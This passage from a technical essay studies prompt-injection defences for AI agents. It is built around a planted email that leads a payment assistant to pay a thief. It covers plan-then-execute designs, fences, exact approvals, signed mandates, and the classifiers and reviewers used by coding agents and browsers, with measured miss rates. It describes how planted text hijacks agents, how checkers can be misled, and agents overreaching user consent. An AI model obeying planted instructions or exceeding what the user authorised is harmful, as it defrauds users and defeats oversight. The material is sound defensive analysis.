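The pattern stops the thief from adding a step to this plan, but it doesn't protect the values that the program fills in later. `invoice.account` has no value until the program reads the inbox. If the model takes the new bank details from the planted email, the program follows the plan exactly and still pays account B.

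A better plan would take the account from somewhere the thief can't write, for example with `account=last_account_paid(invoice.supplier)`. The money would then go to account A whatever the email contained. A thief could still send a false invoice in a real supplier's name, but the matching step might catch it, and if it didn't, the payment would go to the real supplier. A new supplier has no earlier payment to look up, so the plan has to pause for Maya's input. Systems such as CaMeL add more general protection by tagging each value and checking the tags before a call runs.

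Planning first also makes an assistant less flexible. If a supplier writes that last week's invoice was a mistake and Maya should ignore it, the program pays it anyway unless the plan covers such messages. Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance. A programmer, for example, usually can't plan how to fix a bug before looking at the code.

### Comparison with an agent that never obeys planted text

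Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, works out what a plan fixed in advance can guarantee when the model may obey any planted instruction. Each agent in the paper has a trusted planner and a runtime monitor that allows or denies every tool call and every read of untrusted content. The attacker chooses which planted text the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it.

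Leaks are hard to define. The classical standard, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the user's private data. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times fails that standard, even though sharing those times is its purpose. Calling an agent insecure whenever its model follows planted text is also too crude, since following the text sometimes reveals nothing new to the attacker.

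Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same checker but never obeys untrusted content. Take two possible versions of the user's private data, s and s′. An agent X leaks the pair if the attacker can send it some content that makes X behave visibly differently for s than for s′. If L(X) is the set of all pairs that X leaks, the agent is relatively secure when

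$$L(\text{agent}) \subseteq L(\text{reference})$$

An attacker who can't tell two versions of the data apart through the task itself must not be able to do so by planting text.

Two of Dongol's examples show the difference. In the first, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the agent an instruction to send the calendar, without requesting a meeting, and the agent obeys. Alice never authorised this, but the agent is still relatively secure because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting. In the second, the agent also holds a private reset code, and the attacker asks for that too. This agent is not relatively secure, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

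Dongol points out some odd consequences of the definition. Suppose the task lets an attacker submit one guess at a secret and learn whether it was right. For any two secrets, some guess tells them apart, so every pair is already in L(reference). An agent therefore still passes if planted text tricks it into sending the whole secret. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rejects such an agent. An agent can also stop being secure in this sense when a checker becomes stricter, because withdrawing a tool may stop the reference agent from making a disclosure that the agent being tested still makes by another route.

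Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents. Claude Code helped generate the proofs, and the proof-checking program Isabelle verified each one.

### When to withdraw a tool

One of these agents summarises an email for Alice. It looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, although this task doesn't need any. The email contains an instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's site with the account number attached. If the model obeys, the attacker gets the number.

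A fence prevents this. It is a rule in the checker that withdraws certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. The model can still attempt the fetch, but the checker denies it.

Dongol's fence theorem generalises the example. If the checker withdraws every tool that planted text could call, does so at the first untrusted read, and never gives the tools back, then every plan is relatively secure, whichever instructions the model obeys. The theorem has several conditions:

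- Each instruction the model obeys produces a single tool call, not a series of actions.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the checker's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. A difference in how many messages arrive doesn't count as a leak either, though a real recipient would notice it.
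- If the agent may run forever, the model can't go on obeying forever.

The moment of withdrawal matters a great deal. Dongol tested three plans that use the same steps in a different order:

| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, withdraw the sending tool | Planted text can get the secret sent before the withdrawal |
| Read the email, withdraw the sending tool, read a secret | The secret is safe, but planted text can get older private data from the agent's memory sent |
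| Withdraw the sending tool before reading the email | Secure, whatever the model obeys |

An assistant that serves one request after another eventually needs its tools back. Dongol found that restoring a tool is unsafe while an old email is still in the context, because the model may obey the email as soon as it has the tool again. The fix is to restore the tools only after starting a fresh session, which empties the context.

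A fence around Maya's payment tool would have stopped T6, because the assistant read untrusted content at T3, but it would also have stopped every legitimate payment that month. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, since the reference agent runs under the same checker and loses the same tool. As Dongol notes, a checker that denies everything passes the test, so a developer has to check separately that the agent can still do its work. A fence suits an assistant that summarises email, but not Maya's, which has to pay invoices.

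### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval lets an agent use a tool after reading untrusted content. Dongol compares two kinds of approval with the example of an agent that repeatedly reads an email, takes a reply that Alice has approved, and sends that reply. The agent's memory also holds private data that it never sends under the plan.

In the first version, Alice's approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. An attacker asks for the private data by email, and the model obeys after Alice has approved her reply but before the plan sends it. The checker finds a valid approval and lets the private data out. That uses up the approval, so the checker then blocks Alice's own reply.

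In the second version, Alice approves the exact text of her reply. The checker denies the planted message because its content differs from that text, and the approved reply goes out. Dongol proves that this version is relatively secure against every planted attempt to send something, as long as the attacker can't see timing and the model doesn't go on obeying forever.

An attacker who can see timing can still learn whether the private data is identical to the approved reply, because if it is, the planted message passes the check and arrives one step early. This leak is small compared with revealing the private data itself, and most designers would probably accept it.

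This supports the advice to tie a payment approval to the payment's exact arguments. If the harness had treated Maya's "go ahead" as permission for any one payment, another planted email could have caused the model to make a payment she had never seen. An exact approval would have limited T6 to the payment in T4, but this would not have protected Maya, because that payment was already set to go to the thief.

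### Stolen money without a leak

Dongol's proofs cover leaks but not hijacking, in which planted text makes an agent do something harmful without revealing anything to the attacker. The thief who wrote to Maya wants her money, so a proof that T6 reveals none of her private data wouldn't help Maya. A fence or an exact approval can still block a payment, because either one denies calls regardless of their purpose. But the theorems don't show that a checker that passes Dongol's test will stop a theft.

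The proofs also assume that the planner is trusted and sees only the user's request. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because they have no plan that predates the untrusted content and so no reference agent to compare them with. Maya's assistant works this way, as do the many agents that alternate between reasoning and acting.

Values filled in later are a problem here too. In one of Dongol's examples, planted text makes the model overwrite a variable that the plan later sends. The agent then leaks a secret through a call that was already in the plan, so withdrawing tools doesn't help. Account B got into Maya's payment in much the same way, as a bad value in a legitimate step.

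A developer using these results also has to make sure that the agent meets their assumptions. Every call must go through the checker, which must approve each read before the text reaches the model. Refusals must be invisible to the attacker, because an error message can reveal what a denied call contained. The inputs that the plan trusts must come from places an attacker can't write to. Dongol's example of a source that doesn't qualify is a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders, and an address book that Maya's assistant updates from her email wouldn't qualify either.

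### Claude Code's plan mode

According to Anthropic, in Claude Code's plan mode, Claude reads files, runs shell commands to explore the project, and writes a plan. In most sessions, Claude Code blocks edits to the source until the user approves the plan. If auto mode is available, as it usually is, a classifier reviews the exploratory commands. Otherwise, the user has to approve any command outside a built-in read-only set.

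Claude therefore writes the plan after reading. If it has read only the user's own code, this order does no harm, because no stranger has influenced the plan. But projects often include other people's code, and Claude may also have read bug reports or web pages. The plan is then in the same position as T4, and its safety depends on the user's review.

The approval prompt offers three choices:

- approve the plan and switch to auto mode
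- approve the plan and review each edit by hand
- keep planning

If the user started the session with the option to bypass permission checks, the first choice switches to that mode instead, and the user then sees almost no permission prompts. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but it approves the plan when the approval prompt is open, so a user could approve a plan by accident.

With the first choice, the user accepts a list of steps and, with the same keystroke, changes how much Claude Code will ask about from then on. In auto mode, Claude Code runs most edits inside the working folder without consulting the user or the classifier, and it sends most other actions to the classifier. Anthropic sets out the order in which Claude Code evaluates an action, and no step compares the action with the accepted plan. Claude Code therefore treats an edit that wasn't in the plan the same way as one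 the user read and agreed to.

In plan-then-execute, a program runs the plan, so departures from it are easy to recognise. Claude Code's plan, by contrast, is text that the model reads and then tries to follow. Anthropic recommends auto mode for tasks whose general direction the user trusts, but not as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations. It seems right to think of an accepted plan the same way. The plan tells Claude what the user wants but doesn't limit Claude to the steps listed.

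The user can also edit the plan in a text editor before Claude continues, much as they might edit a payment's arguments before approving it.

### Clearing the planning context

The Claude Code setting that lets a user approve a plan and clear the context is off by default, according to *UI & Display*, an unofficial copy of the settings documentation.

Clearing the context is a security measure in one respect, because it removes any planted command that Claude read but ignored while planning. Claude Code withholds the ability to edit during planning and restores it when the user approves, so a command left in the context could still take effect afterwards. This resembles Dongol's loop, in which returning a tool is dangerous as long as the old email is still in the context.

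But Dongol's fresh session works because the planner fixed the plan before the agent read anything. In plan mode, Claude writes the plan after reading, and clearing the context leaves the plan in place. For Maya, clearing would therefore have the same effect as deleting T3 and keeping T4.

Like compaction, clearing may remove limits that the user set during planning, unless the plan repeats them. The harness should therefore save those limits, and its record of what the model had read, before clearing.

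### Does the classifier see the accepted plan?

Once the user approves a plan in auto mode, the classifier is often the only check left before the plan takes effect, so it matters whether the classifier can read the plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier contain the user's messages, the project's instruction file, and Claude's tool calls except for read-only lookups. Claude Code removes tool results so that hostile text in a file can't reach the classifier directly. The documentation doesn't mention the accepted plan, so it's unclear whether the classifier sees it.

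The evidence is mixed on whether Claude Code's classifier sees a plan the user has accepted. An Anthropic release note shows that the tool that ends plan mode returns the plan in its result. Claude Code removes tool results from the classifier's input, but the classifier could still see the plan if Claude also passes it as an argument of the call. However, an Anthropic engineering post lists plan-mode transitions with file reads and searches as tools that can't modify anything, so Claude Code may leave out the call too. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions instead, and the documentation doesn't describe the input to that review.

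Withholding an accepted plan from the classifier prevents it from treating a planted step as something the user wanted. But the classifier then has no evidence that the user read and accepted an unusual step, so it may block that step. If the plan is included, the classifier has to treat it as Claude's text, because otherwise a stranger's idea could be treated as the user's wish as soon as the user clicks "yes".

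In its guide to configuring auto mode, Anthropic says a user's message can clear a block only if it directly and specifically describes the exact action Claude is about to take. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. Accepting a plan with a click probably wouldn't clear a block under this rule, because the user hasn't described the action in their own words, though Anthropic doesn't address the case.

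When a harness restores the plan after clearing the context, it should insert the plan as an assistant's proposal, with a separate record that the user accepted it. If it inserted the plan as a user turn, the model and the classifier would both treat Claude's text as the user's instructions.

### Signed mandates

Payment systems can go further and have the user sign what they approve. Google announced the best-known scheme for agents, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. The protocol calls these signed approvals "mandates". In the version Google first published, a user who is present signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. A user who wants the agent to buy something while they are away signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price. The other parties to the payment can check the signature to detect any later change to the terms.

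In Dongol's terms, a cart mandate approves an exact call, and an intent mandate approves a range of calls. An attacker can exploit either one even when the user's signature is genuine. With a cart mandate, the attacker has to influence what the agent puts in the cart before the user signs. With an intent mandate, the attacker can plant text in a product page to steer the agent to a bad choice that still meets the mandate's conditions.

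Maya's payment shows why it matters when a mandate is signed. A signature proves what she agreed to, but a mandate signed at T5 would have named account B. Suppose instead that she had signed one right after T1, allowing payments for this month's invoices up to a total of 10,000 euros, but only to accounts she had paid before. The thief could not have influenced those terms, because the assistant had not yet read his email. T6 would have failed the check, however convincing the email was.

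### When a revised plan needs a new approval

Plans usually have to change once the assistant starts working through the inbox. An invoice may be higher than expected, or a supplier may have sent two. If the assistant had to ask Maya about every change, she would soon stop reading the questions, but her approval would mean little if it never had to ask.

A workable rule is to ask again when a change allows something that the approved plan did not, or removes a check that the plan contained. Suppose Maya has approved a plan to match the invoice to its order, pay the supplier 4,200 euros into account A, and file the paperwork. The assistant then wants to change it:

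| Change | New approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The amount rises to 4,350 euros | Yes | More money would leave than Maya agreed to |
| The amount falls to 4,000 euros | Not if she approved a maximum | The payment stays within what she allowed |
| The account changes from A to B | Yes, and someone has to verify B | The money could go to a different person |
| The assistant pays before matching the invoice | Yes | The plan used the matching step to check the payment |
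| The assistant files the paperwork before paying | No | Neither step depends on the other |

If Maya approved a payment of exactly 4,200 euros, a harness that compares exact arguments will stop a payment of 4,000 euros, even though it is lower. She could avoid this by approving a maximum, but the harness would then have to apply the maximum to the total paid. Otherwise the assistant could make several payments of 4,000 euros, each under the limit.

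A changed payee or account always needs a new approval because it determines who gets the money. The approval request should show where the new account came from, as the card described earlier does.

A change in the order of steps is the easiest change to miss. Paying and then matching uses the same tool calls as matching and then paying, so a harness that checks each call against a list of approved calls would allow both. In Dongol's examples in the table of fences above, moving one step decided whether the agent leaked. In another pair of Dongol's examples, the checker allows the agent only one message per run. If the plan sends its own message before the agent reads any email, planted text can't get another message sent. If the agent reads the email first, planted text can make it use that one message to send out a secret, and the planned message is never sent.

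The harness should therefore store which steps depend on which, as well as a list of permitted calls. For Maya's invoices, it could refuse to run a payment until the matching step has returned a result. Enforcing this order is easy when a program runs the plan. It is much harder for a coding plan written in ordinary prose, because only a person or another model can judge whether a new step departs from the old ones.

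The assistant shouldn't decide for itself whether a change to an approved plan is minor, because it would be judging after reading whatever prompted the change, and an attacker would describe new bank details as a formality. Claude Code has a similar safeguard for actions that its classifier has blocked. When a user allows one in a message, Anthropic counts that as approval for the named action only, and the classifier blocks later ones again unless the user gave standing permission.

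If the assistant revises an early plan after opening the inbox, the new version also loses the protection of predating the emails, and it ranks as low as T4 did. The old version is still useful as a baseline. If Maya's assistant had begun with a plan to pay suppliers at their usual accounts, the use of account B at T4 would have departed from that plan, and the harness could have stopped the payment without judging whether the email was genuine.

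## What a checker should see before a tool call runs

Ordinary code can check whether the account in a payment is on an approved list, but not whether "clean up the project" covers deleting a particular folder, because that depends on what the user meant. Developers increasingly leave such decisions to a checker that is also a language model. The checker reads the proposed tool call and part of the context, then allows or blocks the call.

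Choosing which part of the context a checker should read is difficult. A checker that reads very little may miss what the user agreed to, but the full context includes any text that misled the assistant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each chosen differently.

### Three checkers in use

Claude Code's auto mode checks tool calls with a two-stage classifier, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). The first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reads the same input and reasons before deciding. That input leaves out tool results, Claude's own messages and the descriptions Claude attaches to its calls. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier receives the user's messages, most tool calls and the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions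 in a terminal or VS Code have started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Its checker, a separate reviewer agent, runs only when Codex tries to cross that boundary or use an app's tool that requires approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the exact action and a compact transcript. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the updates Codex showed the user, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does.

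In Chrome, one model reads web pages and plans the agent's actions, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the planner proposes. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. That gives the critic less context, but Parker argues that its job is also simpler, since it only has to judge whether the action serves the user's stated goal. Parker wrote before Google launched the agent as "auto browse" in January 2026 (The Decoder, *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*), so the critic may have changed since.

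| Part of the context | Auto mode | Auto-review | Chrome's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes | The user's goal |
| Assistant's visible text | No | Yes | Not specified |
| Earlier tool calls | Yes, except lookups | Relevant ones | Not specified |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones | No unfiltered web content |
| Proposed action | The part that will run | In full | Metadata |

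### The case for hiding the assistant's text

Anthropic hides Claude's messages from the classifier so that Claude can't persuade it to make a bad decision. An agent might write that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that the files are definitely its own. An overeager agent can make these claims by mistake, without trying to deceive, and a checker that reads them may accept them.

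Anthropic also argues that the classifier rarely needs tool results. Suppose Claude reads a file that tells it to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation", and then tries to do so. The classifier never sees the file, but it can see that Claude is about to send passwords to an address the user didn't mention.

Biba's rule also supports hiding T3 and T4, because under it a verdict on Maya's payment ranks low whenever the checker has read either one. The thief could still influence the verdict, because the checker has to read T6, which the assistant also wrote after reading the email. An attacker who can influence a call's arguments can get a little text to the checker, for example through a payment's reference field. Parker claims only that web content can't poison Chrome's critic directly.

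### What "go ahead" refers to

A checker that can't see T4 can't tell what Maya approved in T5. Her session could have gone two ways. In the first, the assistant proposes in T4 to match the invoices, pay the supplier and file the paperwork, as before. In the second, it proposes only to match and file, and leaves the payments to her. In both, she answers "Looks good, go ahead", and the assistant then proposes to pay 4,200 euros to account B. She has permitted a payment only in the first version.

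A checker that reads only T1, T5 and T6 receives the same input in both cases, so whatever it decides, it will misjudge her permission in one of them. Using a stronger model as the checker doesn't fix this.

Auto mode deals with this through a prompt that treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes two kinds of block. Nothing the user writes can clear a hard denial, such as the built-in rule against leaking data. A configured exception can clear a soft denial, as can a message in which the user describes the exact action.

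"Looks good, go ahead" describes no action, so if a soft denial covered the payment, Maya would have to write something like "pay Supplier 4,200 euros into account B". Typing the account number might make her notice that it is new. But if she copies it from T4, the classifier receives a genuine user turn with an explicit instruction to pay the thief, and its input doesn't show where she found the number.

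### The payment in each design

All three checkers protect coding agents or a browser, so we have to infer the likely outcome for Maya from their published rules rather than from a test.

Auto mode would probably block T6. Anthropic describes a similar case from its incident log, in which a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode blocks this because the user hadn't named the target. Maya had named neither account B nor account A, where this supplier's money has always gone. The classifier has no record of earlier payments, so it would have the same reason to block the right payment as the wrong one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

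A newer rule in auto mode covers values that come only from hidden tool results. The classifier blocks certain forced deletions when the target is a variable whose value doesn't appear in anything the classifier can read. Claude can clear the block by writing the actual path into the command. This works for deletions because the classifier can infer a good deal from the path about what Claude will delete. It wouldn't help with T6, which already contains the actual account number, because the classifier can't determine from the number whose account it is.

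Codex's reviewer would have the most information. It could see that account B first appeared in an email, that the assistant repeated it as fact, and that "go ahead" answered a plan that included the payment. It might also look up the earlier payments to account A. But the same transcript also supports the thief's story, in which a supplier announces a change of bank, the assistant confirms it and the user agrees. In a post on how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI (2026) says the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. If the reviewer took T5 as authorising everything in T4, it would approve the payment.

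Chrome's critic would probably approve the payment, because paying a supplier serves the goal of dealing with invoices. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, but Maya's mail and her bank are both relevant. The remaining protection is that Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and the agent should also pause before a payment. Maya would then be asked again, and her answer might depend on whether the prompt showed where account B came from.

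Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a checker for its Gemini agent, which works in a cloud browser. The checker compares the user's original request, the steps so far and the exact details of the next action. It then asks the user to confirm any high-impact action, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that tool. Checking the original request makes sense because that request, T1, came before the planted email. But T1 names no account, so T6 doesn't contradict it.

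### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic tested the March version of auto mode on its employees' real tool calls, real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

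The second stage removed most of the false alarms but missed more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate on real overreaching actions amounts to about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee refused one or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same set, so that stage's 6.6% miss rate may be too low.

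In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", the classifier accepted this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar action later. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

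This result is worrying for Maya, whose "go ahead" could easily be taken as consent to more than she meant. But it may be out of date, because Anthropic has since switched the classifier's default to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers described earlier.

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) illustrates the reviewer's workload with 10,000 actions from internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and sent the other 720 for review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

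The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The 0.9% it denied would all be false alarms only if those users were always right, and Trębacz and colleagues themselves argue that users approve commands they don't fully understand. Some of those denials may therefore have been correct, so the approval rate doesn't measure the reviewer's accuracy.

OpenAI used synthetic cases to measure misses. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The team attributes most of the additional misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block, and researchers often agreed with the reviewer. Red-teamers also misled the reviewer into approving commands the user hadn't approved,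 and OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees.

We can't rank the two products from these figures, because Auto mode missed 17% of real cases, Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic ones, and nobody knows which set was harder. The false-alarm rates aren't comparable either, since Anthropic sampled tool calls in general and OpenAI counted only requests to leave the sandbox.

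### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic also commissioned a direct comparison from a testing company, Trajectory Labs. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in mid-July 2026. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic reported the results in August:

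| | With its checker | With no checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The second column shows that, with no checker, the Claude models obeyed the planted text only about twice in 2,160 attempts, if each of the three faced all 720, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed it in about 137 of 720 attempts without a reviewer and 42 with one, a fall of about 69%. The first column therefore doesn't show that a checker does better without the assistant's text and tool results. If anything, the test gives better evidence that Auto-review works than that auto mode does.

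Several other things also differed. Claude Code scans tool results for planted instructions and warns Claude about them, and the test didn't separate the effect of these scans and warnings from the classifier's. OpenAI's model ran at its highest reasoning effort and Anthropic's at a lower setting. The two checkers have different rules and review different sets of actions. The attackers had optimised the scenarios against an older Claude model, which may have made them more or less effective against Codex. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

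The 720 attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios, so even zero successes is weaker evidence than it would be from 720 different scenarios. A type of attack that works in one scenario out of 50 could well be missing from the set.

### Changing only what the checker reads

A fair test would change only the checker's input and keep the agent and the checker's model and rules the same. Anthropic did something like this while building auto mode. When it added Claude's messages and tool results to the input, the checker did worse on the set of real overreaching actions. When it removed the user's messages and left only tool calls, the checker missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

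This is the most relevant evidence for Anthropic's design, but Anthropic gives no figures. The set had only 52 actions, so a difference of a few cases could be due to chance. Anthropic also added the messages and the tool results at the same time, so the result doesn't show which of them made performance worse. A version that added only the message the user was answering, such as T4, might have performed better or worse.

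Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, provide an independent test. They took recorded steps from agent benchmarks and removed the short rationale that the agent had written just before its proposed call. The user's request, the history and the call stayed the same. These are the effects on 1,220 steps that involve prompt injection:

| Checker | Change in harmless steps blocked, without the rationale |
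|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2 points fewer |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.6 points more |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.0 points more |
| AgentDoG, a specialised checker | 11.9 points more |

Claude Sonnet 5 caught the same share of unsafe steps with or without the agent's rationale, so removing the rationale was a clear gain. This supports Anthropic's choice to remove it, since auto mode uses the same model by default, though not for the reason Anthropic gives. The rationale often repeated the planted instruction, which led Claude to treat harmless steps as suspicious but not to allow more unsafe ones. For the other three models, the rationale seems to have helped explain why a step was harmless, and Llama also missed more unsafe steps without it.

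A further test with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash suggests that a checker needs the rationale when it can't read the user's request. On requests that were themselves harmful, Gemini caught as many unsafe steps without the rationale as with it, provided it could read the request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger hid the request as well, it caught 4.4 points fewer. So a model that can't read the request apparently infers what the user wanted from what the agent wrote. Maya's session is awkward because she didn't say what she wanted in her own words.

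None of this tests T4 directly, because the checkers in *ToolRosetta* could still read earlier turns and tool results. The best input for a checker seems to depend on its model, so a developer who changes the model should test again which input works best.

The same study found that the form of a call can also affect the checker's decision. Rewriting the same action as a shell command made four of five specialised checkers block 21 to 47 percentage points more of the harmless steps, but hardly changed the results of the leading general models. Translating the command back into a standard call before the checker read it removed the problem. A harness can avoid the problem for payments by always showing the checker the same few fields, even if the assistant tries to pay through a script.

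### When the evidence of permission is clear

A checker can avoid misjudging consent if it gets clear evidence of it. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund might be lawful while an employee holds a valid delegation and forbidden after someone withdraws it. Each operation appears in two lawful and two forbidden situations, so a checker can't do well just by learning that refunds are risky.

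Two of eight checkers, based on the open-weight models Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly. Among the other six, one general model allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations, and a model trained to recognise harmful content allowed 72. The results show that some models can follow written permissions closely, but these cases stated the policy and the evidence in full, which a session like Maya's doesn't.

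Requiring two checkers to agree before a tool call runs can block many legitimate calls. In a test by Jing and colleagues on 1,215 access requests taken from real policy systems, Qwen3.5-27B made one wrong approval. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard as a second reviewer caught that error but rejected 171 lawful requests that Qwen had allowed. Both reviewers read the same input. A pair in which only one reads the assistant's text might do better, but each reviewer with a veto would still add its own false alarms.

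### Facts supplied by the harness

The harness can supply some of the facts the classifier is missing. If Claude looks up whether a code repository is public, the answer comes back as a tool result, which the classifier doesn't see. But the user can say that the repository is public, or the harness can check and pass the answer to the classifier. Either way, the fact reaches the classifier without the agent's interpretation.

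Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and tells the classifier whether such work exists. It reports untracked files even if the repository's settings would hide them, so those settings can't make a destructive command look safe.

Anthropic has some evidence that such facts help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it rules on handling data and more context about repositories and their visibility. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all these attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because the rules changed too, the improvement can't be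 credited to the facts alone.

Some commands' effects can only be known after they run. The command `make clean` deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command calls. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a checker called Caper that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace. Caper records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted, then gives a model a short report. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state.

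In 102 tasks that hid a destructive action inside an ordinary tool, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, although the researchers ran its classifier on an OpenAI model. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Wu and colleagues also tried giving the checker predicted effects instead of observed ones, which reduced harm but not false alarms.

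Maya's harness can't try out a bank transfer and undo it, but it can show the checker what would be new about the payment. Claude Code lets developers attach a note to a tool result, and its classifier reads the note as context from the application. If Maya's assistant had the same feature, the harness could attach a note with two facts from the approval card described earlier, that account B comes from an outside email and that all earlier payments to this supplier went to account A.

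These facts would give even a checker that never reads T3 or T4 a reason to treat account B differently from account A. The harness would have to present them in its own fixed wording, as on the card.

A similar note could show the checker what "go ahead" referred to. Codex has a narrow version of this for actions that its reviewer has denied. The user picks one from a list, and Codex adds a marker to the context recording that the user approved exactly that action for one retry. The reviewer takes the marker into account but can still refuse. For T5, the harness could record that Maya was answering a proposal to pay 4,200 euros into account B, and that the assistant wrote the proposal after reading outside email. The checker could then see what she had agreed to without reading the assistant's arguments for it. The harness can do this easily if the assistant submits each proposed payment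 as structured fields. If the proposal exists only as prose, another model has to extract the details, and the prose can mislead that model too.

A checker can also use a trusted statement of what the agent is for. In a Microsoft study, *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) turned an agent's configuration and its organisation's policies into a short profile of its purpose and limits. They then tested how well a model could pick out bad runs among more than 10,000 recorded ones. The model's chance of ranking a random bad run above a random good one was 0.843 with no such context, 0.897 with the raw configuration and 0.949 with the profile. The model judged these runs after they had finished, so the gain may differ for a decision before each call. For Maya, the useful line in such a profile would be a rule that every new bank account goes to a person.

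*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) proposes showing the checker a plan. Given only the user's request and the list of tools, a model works out which calls the task should need, and ordinary code compares each later call with that plan. If a call still looks suspicious, a reasoning model decides, using the request, the plan and the earlier calls without their results. Shavit tested the checks only on replayed attacks, because a current agent resisted all of them in a live trial. For Maya, such a plan would be the kind of baseline described earlier, written before the assistant had read the thief's email.

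### Passing work to subagents

An assistant can hand part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent. The assistant's instruction appears in the subagent's context as a user message, so a checker that trusts user turns can mistake it for the user's own request. Suppose Maya's assistant tells a payments subagent to "Pay Supplier 4,200 euros into account B". A checker that reads only the subagent's session would find a user turn describing that exact payment, which auto mode treats as the strongest form of consent.

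Claude Code's classifier checks a subagent's work at three points. It reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still tell Claude's choice from the user's request. It then reviews the subagent's actions under the same rules as the main session. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case something it read misled it. If the classifier finds a problem then, Claude Code keeps the results and puts a warning in front of them.

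For Maya, the first check matters most. It can detect that the assistant chose account B and that Maya never typed it, but it still can't detect what she was told in T4. The last check comes too late to stop a payment.

The last check is more useful for a subagent that only gathers information, but it may not help with false facts. If a subagent reads the inbox and reports that the supplier now uses account B, its history contains only permitted reads. The classifier would have no harmful action to flag, so the thief's claim would return to the main session without a warning. The harness would have to indicate that the report is based on outside email.

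### The project's instruction file

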